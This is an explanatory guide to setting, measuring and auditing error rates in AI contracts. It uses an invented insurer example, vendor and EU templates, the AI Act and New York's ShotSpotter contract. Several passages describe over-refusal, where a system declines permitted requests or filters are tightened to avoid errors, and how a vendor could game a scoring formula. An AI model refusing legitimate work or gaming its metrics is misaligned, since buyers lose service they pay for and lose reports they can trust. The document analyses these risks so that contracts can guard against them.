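# Acceptable error rates in AI contracts: how to specify, measure and audit them without inviting gaming

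## What is an agreed error rate, and what do AI contracts say about it now?

An agreed error rate is the share of wrong results that the buyer and vendor of an AI system decide in advance to accept. Most current AI systems learn from examples and answer by statistical inference, so even a well-built one gets some cases wrong, and no vendor could honour a contract that demanded perfection. Besides setting a percentage, the parties have to settle which cases count, who decides that a result is wrong, and what happens if the system exceeds the agreed rate. The percentage and these rules together make up the tolerance.

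Consider an insurer that receives 10,000 claims a month and buys an AI system to pick out the ones an investigator should look at. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Suppose 200 of the 10,000 really do need an investigator. A clerk who spends five minutes on each claim needs more than 800 hours to sort the month's claims by hand, and clerks make mistakes as well. The system flags 460 claims, which take under 40 hours to read. For a saving of that size the insurer may well put up with some wrong results, depending on what a wrong result costs. The month turns out like this:

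| | Needed an investigator | Did not need one |
|---|---|---|
| System flagged the claim | 160 | 300 |
| System let the claim through | 40 | 9,500 |

The system got 340 of 10,000 claims wrong, an *error rate* of 3.4% and an accuracy of 96.6%. The 300 claims it wrongly flagged are *false alarms*, and the 40 it should have flagged but didn't are *misses*. *Sensitivity* is the share of claims needing an investigator that the system flagged (160 of 200, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of claims not needing one that it left unflagged (9,500 of 9,800, or about 97%). *Precision* is the share of its flags that were right (160 of 460, or about 35%), so investigators find nothing in roughly two of every three flagged claims.

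All of these numbers describe the same system in the same month, and a vendor would probably not advertise the 35%. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here because the claims that should be flagged are rare. A system that flagged nothing would make only 200 errors and be 98% accurate, which is higher than the actual system's accuracy.

Two more terms come up in nearly every contract. A *validation set* is a collection of cases with known answers, used to score the system. If the insurer's experts have already settled 1,000 old claims and the system agrees with them on 966, it scores 96.6% on that set, though its score on next month's claims may differ. A *service-level agreement*, or SLA, is the part of a contract that sets measurable targets and the remedies for missing them. The familiar kind covers uptime. A promise that an online service will be available 99.9% of the time allows about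 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month.

Now suppose the insurer's contract has no figures, only a warranty that the system will perform "accurately in all material respects". The insurer discovers the 40 misses, some of them fraudulent claims that it paid. Its lawyers argue that the errors are material, and the vendor's lawyers answer that the system sorted 9,660 claims correctly. Both sides have a case, because the warranty doesn't specify whether to judge materiality claim by claim or over the whole month, or how to weigh a miss against a false alarm. A judge could eventually decide, but the parties couldn't tell from the contract whether the system was good enough.

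### Standard terms, and the deals that depart from them

Many vendors' standard terms give the buyer less than that warranty. In April 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis reported, in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, that standard subscription agreements for AI products frequently disclaim any warranty of accuracy or fitness for purpose. Where AI is part of a core business process, however, the firm increasingly sees deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty on the vendor to fix the problem when outputs fall short. It adds that the thresholds take a lot of time to create.

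Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar starting point for AI agents, systems that carry out a task across several pieces of software with little human involvement. According to the firm, off-the-shelf agent contracts typically commit the vendor to availability and nothing else about performance. The firm thinks disclaiming accuracy made some sense for chatbots, whose users knew they had to check the answers. It makes much less sense for agents, because a buyer who has to check everything an agent does loses most of the benefit of using one.

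Faegre Drinker proposes two solutions. The vendor can run the agent itself and sell the finished work, taking responsibility for quality as an outsourcing company does for its staff. Or the parties can keep the subscription contract and add measures such as error rates, accuracy rates and turnaround time. Where those are hard to calculate, the firm suggests comparing the buyer's spending with its past costs, but concedes that this doesn't address concerns about accuracy. The insurer's cost report, for example, would show nearly 800 hours saved but would not include the 40 misses until somebody found them.

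Both firms describe what their lawyers come across rather than counting contracts, and both sell help with negotiating such terms, so the direction of change seems believable but its size is unknown.

### A template written for buyers

*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (July 2026) offers model wording for buyers who want more than a disclaimer. Bridge, Costales and seven colleagues wrote it for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade body. Six of the nine work in-house at large companies, including Caterpillar and Capital One. The toolkit's opening positions favour the customer, and vendors will bargain them down, so a gap in the template will probably be wider in a signed contract.

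Their accuracy warranty begins with the phrase from the insurer's contract, "accurately in all material respects", but ties it to numerical targets in an attached SLA. According to notes for the drafting lawyer, accuracy can mean that the facts in an output are right, that the system completed the task correctly, that the output has the agreed format, or that the system put a case in the right category. The insurer cares mainly about categories, so a vendor with an excellent record on format might not help the insurer at all.

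The warranty leads to the SLA, which has a blank percentage for each category of task, to be scored on a validation set "specified in Schedule A-1". Schedule A-1 is a placeholder that lists what somebody still has to draft: the task categories, the source and labelling of the validation set, the metrics, how often to measure, and how to measure hallucinations and refusals. The right percentage depends on the deal, so it is reasonable to leave it blank. The missing method is a more serious omission, because what any percentage means depends on how it is measured. Availability, by contrast, has a suggested figure (99.9%) and a formula.

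The SLA sets two more kinds of target for systems that write text. The hallucination rate is the percentage of outputs containing factually inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claims. If the insurer's system also wrote 1,000 claim summaries and 30 of them contained at least one false statement, the rate would be 3%. A summary with one wrong date would count the same as one with an invented injury. The refusal rate is the percentage of proper requests for permitted tasks that the system declines or fails to process, for example 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The drafters worry that a vendor will tighten its content filters until the service no longer does its job. A contract also needs both targets because a system can avoid false statements by declining difficult requests.

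The remedies are lopsided. The suggested terms give the buyer a service credit (a reduction in fees) of 10% when monthly availability drops below 99.9%, rising to 25% below 99.5% and 50% below 99.0%. Missing an accuracy, hallucination or refusal target earns no credit. Instead, the buyer can cancel the affected service and get a refund of prepaid fees for the remaining time, but only after failures in two consecutive measurement periods. Suppose the insurer's target is 97% and the scores run 94, 97, 94, 97. The vendor misses the target in half the periods but never twice in a row, so the right to cancel never arises. The template also doesn't define the length of a measurement period for accuracy. If accuracy is measured quarterly, two failures in a row take six months.

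Bridge and colleagues provide that credits are not the buyer's only remedy, and they warn lawyers to resist vendors who want to make them the only one. The insurer could therefore still sue over material or repeated failures. It would again have to argue about what "material" means, but it could at least cite a missed target.

The vendor also measures its own performance, reports the results to the buyer every month and gives "reasonable access" to the underlying data. The two sides settle disagreements using the vendor's data and the method in the unwritten schedule, so an insurer that suspects the vendor of judging its own mistakes leniently has to make its case from those same judgments. The toolkit contains a proper audit right, with staff interviews and an independent auditor, but it covers only the vendor's security obligations.

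The template is much stronger on changes to the model. The vendor may not make a change that materially degrades an accuracy target. If it proposes a change likely to do so, it must give notice and let the customer stay on the old version or leave without penalty. The customer may also *pin* a version (keep using it unchanged) for a suggested 12 months after its general release. After that, the vendor can retire it on 90 days' notice.

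Bridge and colleagues expect vendors to object that AI accuracy is probabilistic, that the parties may dispute the measurements, and that results depend on the customer's inputs. They advise accepting that the commitment is statistical, writing the method down clearly, and limiting the promise to tasks that are feasible to measure. This seems right as far as it goes, but the toolkit doesn't set out the method itself.

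The omission matters more because in another clause the customer acknowledges that outputs may be inaccurate and takes responsibility for reviewing them before relying on them. A vendor would surely cite that clause in a dispute. The liability clause keeps the vendor liable for breaching its service levels, but that protects the insurer only if the contract contains a measurable service level.

### The European model clauses

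The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary schedule that public bodies in the EU can attach to their contracts with suppliers. "High-risk" is a legal category in the EU's AI Act for systems that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 8 of the clauses requires the supplier to ensure that the system achieves "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity and performs consistently. The levels of accuracy and the metrics belong in Annex G, but its only line is "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Because that line doesn't mention metrics, an official who followed it literally could write "95%" without stating what the 95% is a share of. Annex H, on robustness and security, also asks the parties to describe the measures, but adds that the system should withstand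 faults and attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with the data from which the system learns).

The procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls Article 8 "but an empty shell" and finds the Commission's commentary on it equally limited. In an earlier post on the 2023 version, he predicted that buyers would fill the blanks by pointing to technical standards, leave them for negotiation with the vendor, or ask bidders to propose their own accuracy terms. In each case, he argued, the public buyer becomes a "rule-taker". Only a few skilled and well-funded buyers could write demanding annexes themselves, and they have little need for a template. He recommends a library of worked-out options for each annex.

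There is a reasonable argument for leaving the figure in Annex G blank. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, a guide to the clauses for company lawyers, says that the parties must understand the use before they write the contract and that no single set of clauses suits every system. It suggests that even the lighter version of the European clauses may be too much for marketing text that a human team reviews and answers for. If Annex G had a default of 95%, hurried officials would copy it, even though it would be far too strict for some systems and dangerously lax for others.

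That argument justifies leaving the number blank in a template. It is a much weaker reason to omit how errors should be measured, since every contract for a system that sorts cases involves a choice between sensitivity and precision, or between a random sample and a vendor's test set. Sanchez-Graells is asking for worked options rather than a universal figure, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. The main obstacle may be the labour that Morgan Lewis mentions. Somebody has to build thresholds for each kind of task, and if the template leaves them out, every buyer has to build them separately.

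The European clauses are better outside Annex G, the example their critics cite most. The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the parties or the supplier set in advance, and must run tests in the buyer's environment on request. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy both overall and for specific groups of people.

The audit right is also far wider than in the American toolkit. The public body can audit compliance with all the clauses once a year, and again after any substantial modification, using an independent auditor if it wishes. It pays for the auditor. It also normally compensates the supplier for its costs, unless the audit reveals a failure. A supplier that does not fix the defects by the deadline in the audit report is in default. The conclusions an auditor can reach about accuracy still depend on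 what is written in Annex G. The audit section appears in the high-risk version, but the light version has no equivalent, according to the Oregon State Bar's comparison.

### What the AI Act will make vendors declare

The Act's own provision on accuracy is worded much like the model clauses. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, meaning those who develop such systems or put their name on them, must declare their systems' accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not set a minimum level or prescribe a metric. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with specialist bodies.

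These duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). One reason they gave was that the technical standards meant to help vendors comply were late. Sanchez-Graells expected buyers to rely on those same standards. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

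Even then, the Act will not cover some systems. Under the amended transition rule in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the regulation, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change.

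A declaration is also weaker than a tolerance. Article 15 doesn't oblige the vendor to reach the declared score on the buyer's own cases, or to pay if the system falls short. A buyer who wants that has to make the declared figure a contractual target. Buyers can ask for the figure before 2027. The European Commission's model clauses already require the supplier to include in the instructions for use the tested level of accuracy, its metrics, and any known circumstances that may affect them.

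### The parts of a complete tolerance

Together, the two templates have usable wording on remedies, audits and model changes, but neither specifies how to draw the sample, who grades it, or how many errors in it count as a failure. A complete tolerance needs eight parts. The right-hand column below gives an example of each for the insurer, assuming it cares most about misses and has agreed to a sensitivity of 80%. These examples are not recommended values.

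| Part | What the parties settle | In the insurer's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which results are errors, and of what kind | A miss is an unflagged claim that met the insurer's written criteria for investigation |
| Denominator | The set of cases over which they count errors | All claims that met those criteria, not all claims |
| Sample | Which cases someone checks, and how many | 100 claims that met the criteria, found by reading about 5,000 drawn at random from live use |
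| Grader | Who decides whether a result is an error | Two investigators who cannot see the system's answer, with a third for disagreements |
| Acceptance rule | How the sample becomes a pass or a fail | Pass if the system flagged 80 or more; draw a second sample at 73 to 79; fail below 73 |
| Remedy | What the buyer receives after a failure | A fee reduction that grows with the shortfall, and a right to cancel after two failures in any four tests |
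| Audit | How the buyer can check the result | Access to raw outputs and the right to have any sampled claim graded again |
| Change rule | What happens when the model or the claims change | The vendor repeats the test before moving live claims to a new version |

The acceptance rule is the easiest of these to overlook, because a target of 80% already looks like a rule. The target alone doesn't settle whether the vendor has failed if the insurer checks 100 claims and the system flagged 78 of them. A system whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% will score below 80% on about 44% of such samples by chance. Under the rule in the table, the same system would fail outright on its first sample only about 3% of the time. However, a somewhat worse system will sometimes pass too, and the parties have to decide how much of that risk each of them carries.

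## What should count as an error?

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) uses ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire through more than 2,000 acoustic sensors. Its contract sets a numerical target, a formula for scoring it and a fee reduction for missing it, so it covers accuracy more completely than either of the templates above. In 2022 the system met the target almost everywhere outside Manhattan. But in the eight months that city auditors sampled, officers who went to the scene confirmed shootings after at most one in five alerts.

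The two results are compatible because the contract counts shootings the system failed to report, while the auditors looked at what officers found when it did report one.

### How New York scores its gunshot detector

When several sensors pick up a sharp bang, software works out where it came from and classifies it. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and has about a minute to confirm or change the classification. If the employee thinks it was a gunshot, the police receive an alert and send officers. People disagree about whether to call this AI. In the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), city staff describe the software as artificial intelligence. The NYPD removed a statement that the system uses no AI from its policy document, *ShotSpotter* (2026), after members of the public pointed out that the term has no standard definition. The contract problem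 is the same either way, because the buyer is paying for a system that classifies sounds and sometimes gets them wrong.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, sets out the terms. (The comptroller is the city's elected financial watchdog.) SoundThinking promised to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and to locate it within 25 metres, leaving aside silenced weapons and small-calibre rounds. The score for each borough each month is:

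published / (published + missed + false negatives)

*Published* incidents are the alerts sent to the police. *Missed* incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings that the system didn't detect. *False negatives* are shootings that the system detected but the software or the employee classified as another noise. If a borough scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. For Manhattan, the credit would be about $23,200, based on the annual fee of $602,504 that SoundThinking (2024) listed in its response to the audit.

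The numerator should be the number of real shootings the system reported, since the promise is about gunfire. Instead it is the number of alerts, so an alert about a car backfiring raises the score as much as an alert about a shooting.

The insurer's system flagged 460 claims, most of them wrongly, and missed 40. Its sensitivity was 80%, but New York's formula would give it 460 / (460 + 40), or 92%, which would pass a 90% target.

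In February 2022 ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 more. Its score was 105 / (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. The vendor could have reached 90% by cutting the 30 failures to 11, or by sending 165 more alerts with the same 30 failures, which would have made the score 270 / 300. Those extra alerts could all have been fireworks, in which case officers would have driven to every one without learning of another shooting.

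The target took effect in March 2022, so the vendor owed nothing for February. Manhattan then scored 88%, 92% and 86% in April, May and June, which earned the city a credit for the quarter. April had 149 alerts and 21 failures, so 40 more alerts of any quality would have raised that month to 90% and cancelled the credit. In the following quarter, 25 more alerts in September would have done the same. Together, the 65 extra alerts could have saved the vendor about $46,000, even if they were all worthless.

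### Unconfirmed alerts

The formula leaves out false alarms, so the auditors tried to count them using what officers recorded after each alert. They counted an alert as a confirmed shooting if officers found a weapon, ballistic evidence, video, a witness or a victim, made an arrest on the spot, or had a 911 call reporting a shooting. By that standard, the police confirmed 20% of alerts in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in each month from January to June 2023. The months are not a random sample, and the auditors caution that their results can't be projected to other periods. They picked July 2022 because it had the lowest performance score.

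In June 2023 the police received 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and recorded 47 as unfounded because the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. They classed the other 771 as unconfirmed because they found no evidence either way. Officers spent about 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, which don't affect the vendor's score.

When an audit of the NYPD's gunshot-detection system came out, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander complained in *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) that 87% of alerts sent officers to loud noises that weren't confirmed shootings. The figure is accurate, but a hurried reader will take it to mean that 87% of alerts were false. The police replied that a lack of evidence "is not definitive proof that no crime has occurred". They also told the auditors that their records cover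 only what officers found on the first visit, and that detectives may confirm some shootings later. Nobody can check how many, because the department doesn't record those later confirmations.

SoundThinking made the same argument at greater length. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and casings from a shot fired inside a car often stay in the car. Most bullets hit nobody. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and at night officers have little access to private cameras. These are good reasons to doubt that all 771 alerts were false, though they do nothing to establish that the alerts were gunfire. The share of alerts that were right in June 2023 therefore depends on a decision about the unconfirmed ones:

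| How the unconfirmed alerts count | Alerts that were right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As false alarms | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Not at all | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| As shootings | 893 of 940 | 95% |

Supporters and critics of ShotSpotter can each find a row that supports their view. Figures from Sacramento can also be read both ways. The city received 4,136 alerts between 2020 and 2024, and residents called about only 607 of them. The City of Sacramento presents the other 3,529 as gunfire that the police would not otherwise have heard about. A sceptic could say that residents didn't call because they heard no gunfire, and that the alerts may have been false.

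SoundThinking's strongest point is that the police would not otherwise learn of most gunfire. It quotes a 2018 police report that 75% to 80% of shots fired in New York are not reported to 911. But this also undermines the company's own score, because a miss enters the formula only if the police learn of the shooting in some other way, usually from a caller or a patrol. If most gunfire goes unreported, the score leaves out most of the system's misses.

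Suppose that all 105 of Manhattan's alerts in February 2022 were real, and that the 30 known failures were the 20% to 25% that somebody reported. There would then have been 120 to 150 failures, and the score would be between 41% and 47%. This estimate is crude because patrols find some shootings that nobody calls in, and gunfire that the sensors miss may be easier or harder for residents to hear than other gunfire. Still, if the 20% to 25% reporting rate is good enough to defend the unconfirmed alerts, it should also apply to the misses.

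The formula's underlying fault is that it requires evidence for a miss but not for an alert. A fairer score would require evidence for both, dividing the number of confirmed shootings the system reported by the number of all confirmed shootings in the area. Even that would probably overstate the system's performance a little, because an alert sends officers to the right street corner, where they are more likely to find casings that confirm the shooting.

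The audit also doesn't show that SoundThinking sent alerts it didn't believe in. In a one-page summary, the New York City Comptroller (2024) claims that the performance standards "result in over-reporting", but the full audit makes the narrower point that they produce artificially high ratings. The evidence shows only that the vendor had no financial reason to hold back a doubtful alert.

The monthly figures for Manhattan are slight evidence that the vendor wasn't gaming the formula. In the four months of 2022 that met the target, the system averaged about 13 failures a month, against 20 in the other eight, while the number of alerts was only about 10% higher. Manhattan therefore seems to have met the target mainly because the system missed less. A vendor determined to game the formula also probably wouldn't have paid two credits that 65 more alerts would have avoided.

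All five boroughs scored above 90% in the first half of 2023, but the share of alerts confirmed citywide was lower than in the two sampled months of 2022. More liberal alerting could explain this, as could a fall in the number of shootings or a change in how hard officers searched. The audit can't separate these explanations.

### The contract after the audit

The auditors recommended that the police not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, and that they develop a standard that accounts for the unconfirmed alerts. The police answered that they were open to a better standard but the auditors hadn't given them one. The complaint was fair, because seeing what is wrong with the formula is much easier than deciding what to do about 771 unverifiable alerts.

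In February 2025 Lander's office declined to register the renewal. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives procedural reasons, chiefly an option for an extra year that the city's rules didn't allow. The office said the audit played no part, but repeated that the contract had no penalties for false positives. SoundThinking responded that all its New York contracts, including the proposed renewal, have strict service levels and financial penalties. Both statements can be true, because the penalties in the 2021 terms were for misses.

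Two weeks later SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement refers to a contractual "90% accuracy rate" and an average of 94% in 2024, but mentions no limit on false alarms. Accuracy would ordinarily take false alarms into account, but if the 94% comes from the same formula, there could have been any number of them. The police were still using the system in February 2026, and the NYPD policy more cautiously describes its alerts as reports of "possible gunfire".

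Sacramento's agreement with the same vendor, which went to its city council in September 2025, has more detailed definitions but some of the same problems. A miss counts only if the city has "physical or other credible evidence" of gunfire. A success is a "Gunfire Incident" that the system located accurately, and the contract doesn't expressly require evidence for it. However, the contract defines an accurate location as one within 25 metres of "the confirmed shooter's location". The city could argue that an alert with no confirmed shooter can't be a success. The vendor could answer that the parties used "Verified Incident" for the failures and deliberately chose a different term for the successes. Applied to New York's alerts in June 2023, the first reading would give at most 122 successes and the second could give 940.

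The agreement also requires SoundThinking's reviewers to report a sound to the police as "probable gunfire" when they can't decide whether it was gunfire. That may well be what the city wants, since ignoring a real shooting could lead to a death. But a city that makes that choice needs to know how many false alarms to expect, and the agreement sets no limit on them. Even the detection target has little force, because it is one of three standards, along with how fast employees review alerts and how often the service is available. The city gets a free week of service only if SoundThinking misses two of the three in a quarter, so the company could miss the detection target every quarter and owe nothing if it met the other two.

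### The denominator

Even if the parties agree on every error, they can calculate different error rates because they divide by different totals.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that lets models decline to answer. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the firm reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. The rate does not show that the model is wrong more often than it is right, because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly.

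To convert this rate into others, we need to know how often the model was right. We assume 70%, a round number slightly above the 67% that Artificial Analysis listed as the highest accuracy on the test before this model came out. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would then answer 700 correctly and 177 wrongly, and decline 123.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 177 of 300 | 59% |
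| All questions | 177 of 1,000 | 17.7% |
| Answers given | 177 of 877 | 20.2% |

An employee deciding whether to trust an answer needs the 20.2%. A manager estimating how many wrong answers next month's 1,000 questions will produce needs the 17.7%. The 59% describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer, which is useful in choosing a model for obscure questions. It would be a poor contractual target, because a much better model can score worse on it. A model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines 5, gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as the first model, yet its rate on this measure is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

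Weak models can also do well on this measure. The lowest rate on the firm's evaluations page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declines almost every question it can't answer correctly will have a low rate, even if it can answer very few.

In the model contract from the Intellectual Property Owners Association, Bridge and colleagues define the hallucination rate as a share of outputs but don't specify whether a refusal counts as an output. The model in the example has a rate of 17.7% if refusals count and 20.2% if they don't, so a vendor with a limit of 18% would be in breach only if refusals were excluded.

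The choice of questions affects an error rate as much as the calculation does. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions from AA-Omniscience, which had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models' scores fell, and the firm had to explain that the models hadn't got worse. Such a revision is sensible for a public ranking, but in a contract it could suddenly put a vendor in breach. Adding easy questions could likewise let a vendor that should have failed meet the target. The contract therefore has to fix the kinds of cases in the denominator, and their proportions, for as long as the target applies.

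The same goes for a buyer's own live cases, whose mix nobody controls. The insurer's 40 misses are 20% of the claims that needed an investigator but only 0.4% of all claims. If the vendor chooses the denominator, it will probably prefer the 0.4%. If the system then starts handling thousands of simple windscreen claims that almost never need investigating, that rate will fall further even though the system hasn't improved.

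### Paying for resolved conversations

When a vendor charges for each customer-service conversation that its AI agent "resolves", the definition of "resolved" directly affects the bill. Few customers say that their problem is solved, and many just stop typing, either because the answer worked or because they gave up. The contract has to specify how to count these conversations.

Suppose a contract sets a price of $1 for each resolution, and the AI handles 1,000 conversations (the numbers are invented). In 350, the customer confirms the problem is solved, in 250 the customer asks for a human, and in 400 the customer just leaves. Of the 400 who leave, 220 have what they needed and 180 don't. Of those 180, 120 contact the company again within a week and 60 never return.

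| What counts as resolved | Resolutions billed | Unsolved problems billed | Solved problems not billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms it | 350 | 0 | 220 |
| The customer doesn't ask for a human | 750 | 180 | 0 |
| As above, and no further contact within a week | 630 | 60 | 0 |

Counting silence as success more than doubles the bill compared with counting only confirmations, and in almost a quarter of the cases the buyer pays for, the customer's problem remains. It also rewards the vendor for making a human hard to reach. Counting only confirmations, however, is unfair to the vendor and tempts it to pester customers for a thumbs-up.

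The third rule is the best of these, but the vendor's system may record only chats, and so miss a customer who leaves the chat and telephones the next day. The buyer therefore has to match its telephone, email and chat records, and the contract has to specify when a second query counts as the same problem as the first. Even then, the rule misses the 60 people who gave up for good, some of whom may have taken their business elsewhere. To estimate their number, the buyer can call a random sample of customers who did not make contact again and ask whether they gave up.

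As with ShotSpotter, a lack of evidence counts in the vendor's favour, and only the buyer can collect that evidence. Buyers should first check how an outcome-priced contract counts a customer who says nothing.

### Writing the definition

The parties should first settle what unit to count. ShotSpotter's contracts count incidents, so a burst of ten rounds is one success or one failure. The auditors removed duplicate alerts before arriving at 940. Otherwise, a single bang reported twice would have counted as two. For written output, the choice of unit can change the error rate tenfold. If each of the insurer's 1,000 claim summaries makes ten factual statements, and the 30 faulty ones contain one false statement each, then 3% of summaries are wrong but only 0.3% of statements. A buyer whose staff act on whole summaries should count summaries. The choice is harder when a fraud ring files five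 linked claims and the insurer's system misses all five. If one investigation would have caught them all, there is a decent argument for counting a single miss, but the parties should settle this before it happens.

Misses and false alarms need separate limits. Any formula that combines them lets the vendor offset one with the other, and New York's is worse because false alarms help the vendor. For misses, the insurer can require a sensitivity of at least 80%. For false alarms, it has to choose between two easily confused measures: precision, the share of flags that are right, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless claims that are flagged. Precision is closer to what investigators experience, but it depends on how many claims really need investigating, which the vendor doesn't control. If that number fell from 200 a month to 100, the same system would flag 80 claims rightly and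 about 303 wrongly. Its precision would drop from 35% to 21%, but its false positive rate would stay at about 3%. Limiting the false positive rate is fairer to the vendor, and the insurer can protect its investigators with a separate cap on total flags.

The same solution doesn't quite work for gunfire, because nobody can count all the bangs in a city that weren't shots. A city could instead limit the number of false alarms per square mile each month. Or it could apply the same standard of evidence to ShotSpotter alerts and to 911 calls reporting gunfire, and compare the shares that officers confirm. If officers confirm few of either, the low figure for ShotSpotter may reflect how hard it is to find casings in the dark. The comparison would be imperfect, since a caller is also a witness, but New York would have learned more from it than from the 13% alone.

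Cases that nobody can verify should have their own category, and the contract should say how to handle them. New York credited them all to the vendor by default. Treating them all as errors would be just as arbitrary, and leaving them out rewards whichever side is worse at finding evidence. A practical alternative is to investigate a random sample thoroughly. In June 2023 the police could have drawn 100 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts, gone back for private video, and asked independent experts to listen to the recordings without knowing which alerts officers had already confirmed. If 60 of the 100 had turned out to be gunfire, the best estimate would be that about 463 of the 771 were real. Together with the 122 confirmed shootings, those would make up roughly 62% of all alerts. SoundThinking did send the comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it considers obvious gunfire. They may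 well be gunfire, but because the company selected them, they can't show what share of the other unconfirmed alerts were real.

Results that are partly right cause less obvious disputes. Under Sacramento's formula, a shot that the system detects but places 26 metres from the shooter is as much a failure as one it misses. This seems harsh to the vendor, but both sides can apply the rule with a map. If the contract instead gives partial credit, such as half a point for a detected shot in the wrong place, the parties have to agree on the fractions, and a system that is always slightly wrong can still get a respectable average. It is usually better to list the separate requirements, such as detection and location, mark each one pass or fail, and give each its own target. Separate rules are needed for how severe each failure is.

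Before signing, the parties can test the definition of an error on about 30 old cases, marking them separately. If the insurer's investigator finds six misses and the vendor's analyst finds two, they can review the four disputed cases and rewrite the definition before any money is at stake.

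## How many cases must be checked, and who should grade them?

Suppose the insurer's system now summarises every claim, 10,000 a month, and the contract allows false statements in no more than 2% of the summaries. Comparing one summary with its file takes about ten minutes, so nobody will check all 10,000. The insurer checks 500 at random and finds 7 that contain false statements, or 1.4%.

The vendor will say it has met the target, while the insurer can't be confident that the system is within the limit, because a system with a true error rate of exactly 2% would show 7 errors or fewer in about 22% of such samples. Both sides have read the sample correctly, but the contract sets a limit without an acceptance rule for deciding whether a sample passes.

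### Three ways to apply a 2% limit

The obvious rule is to pass the vendor if a sample of 500 cases contains no more than 10 errors (2%).

A cautious buyer would want evidence that the true error rate is below 2%, and can get it by requiring the 95% upper confidence bound to be below 2%. This bound is the highest true rate compatible with the sample, in the sense that any higher rate would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 1.8% with 4 errors in 500 cases and about 2.1% with 5, so the buyer would accept at most 4.

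A vendor would rather reverse the burden of proof, so that it fails only if the sample shows, with the same confidence, that its true error rate is above 2%. It could then make up to 15 errors and still pass.

| True error rate | Passes if 4 errors allowed | Passes if 10 allowed | Passes if 15 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 3% | 58% | 95% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 11% | 57% |
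| 4% | under 0.1% | 1% | 15% |

All three rules are defensible readings of "no more than 2%". A system with half the permitted error rate fails more often than it passes under the strictest rule, while one that makes 50% more errors than the contract allows usually passes under the most lenient.

The *buyer's risk* is the chance that a system bad enough to reject will pass. The *vendor's risk* is the chance that a system good enough to accept will fail. Neither means anything until the parties say what rates count as bad and good. If 2% is bad and 1% is good, the 4-error rule carries a buyer's risk of 3% and a vendor's risk of 56%. Changing the number of permitted errors only moves risk from one side to the other. To reduce both, somebody has to check more cases. The next table keeps the buyer's risk below 5% throughout:

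| Cases checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a 1% system passes | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 25 |
| 500 | 4 | 44% | 83 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 167 |
| 1,500 | 20 | 92% | 250 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | 333 |

The vendor gains most from the larger samples here, so it seems fair to let it pay for them. The parties can also agree on the risks first and then calculate the sample size. Keeping the buyer's risk to at most 5% and the vendor's risk to at most 10% takes about 1,500 cases.

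They have to settle this before anyone draws the sample, since a system with 7 errors passes under two of the rules and fails under the third. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, argues for fixing the acceptable failure probability publicly and in advance. It also recommends fixing the range of inputs the promise covers, which for the insurer might include badly scanned or handwritten forms.

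### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers faced this problem long before anyone bought AI. An army that orders a million bolts can't test every one, and some tests destroy the bolt. The American military therefore used MIL-STD-105, a set of tables giving the number of items to inspect and the number of defects to allow. The standard grew out of work at Bell Labs in the 1930s and first appeared during the Second World War, according to the consultant John D. Cook. The military cancelled it in 1995, but civilian standards based on it, such as ISO 2859-1, are still in use.

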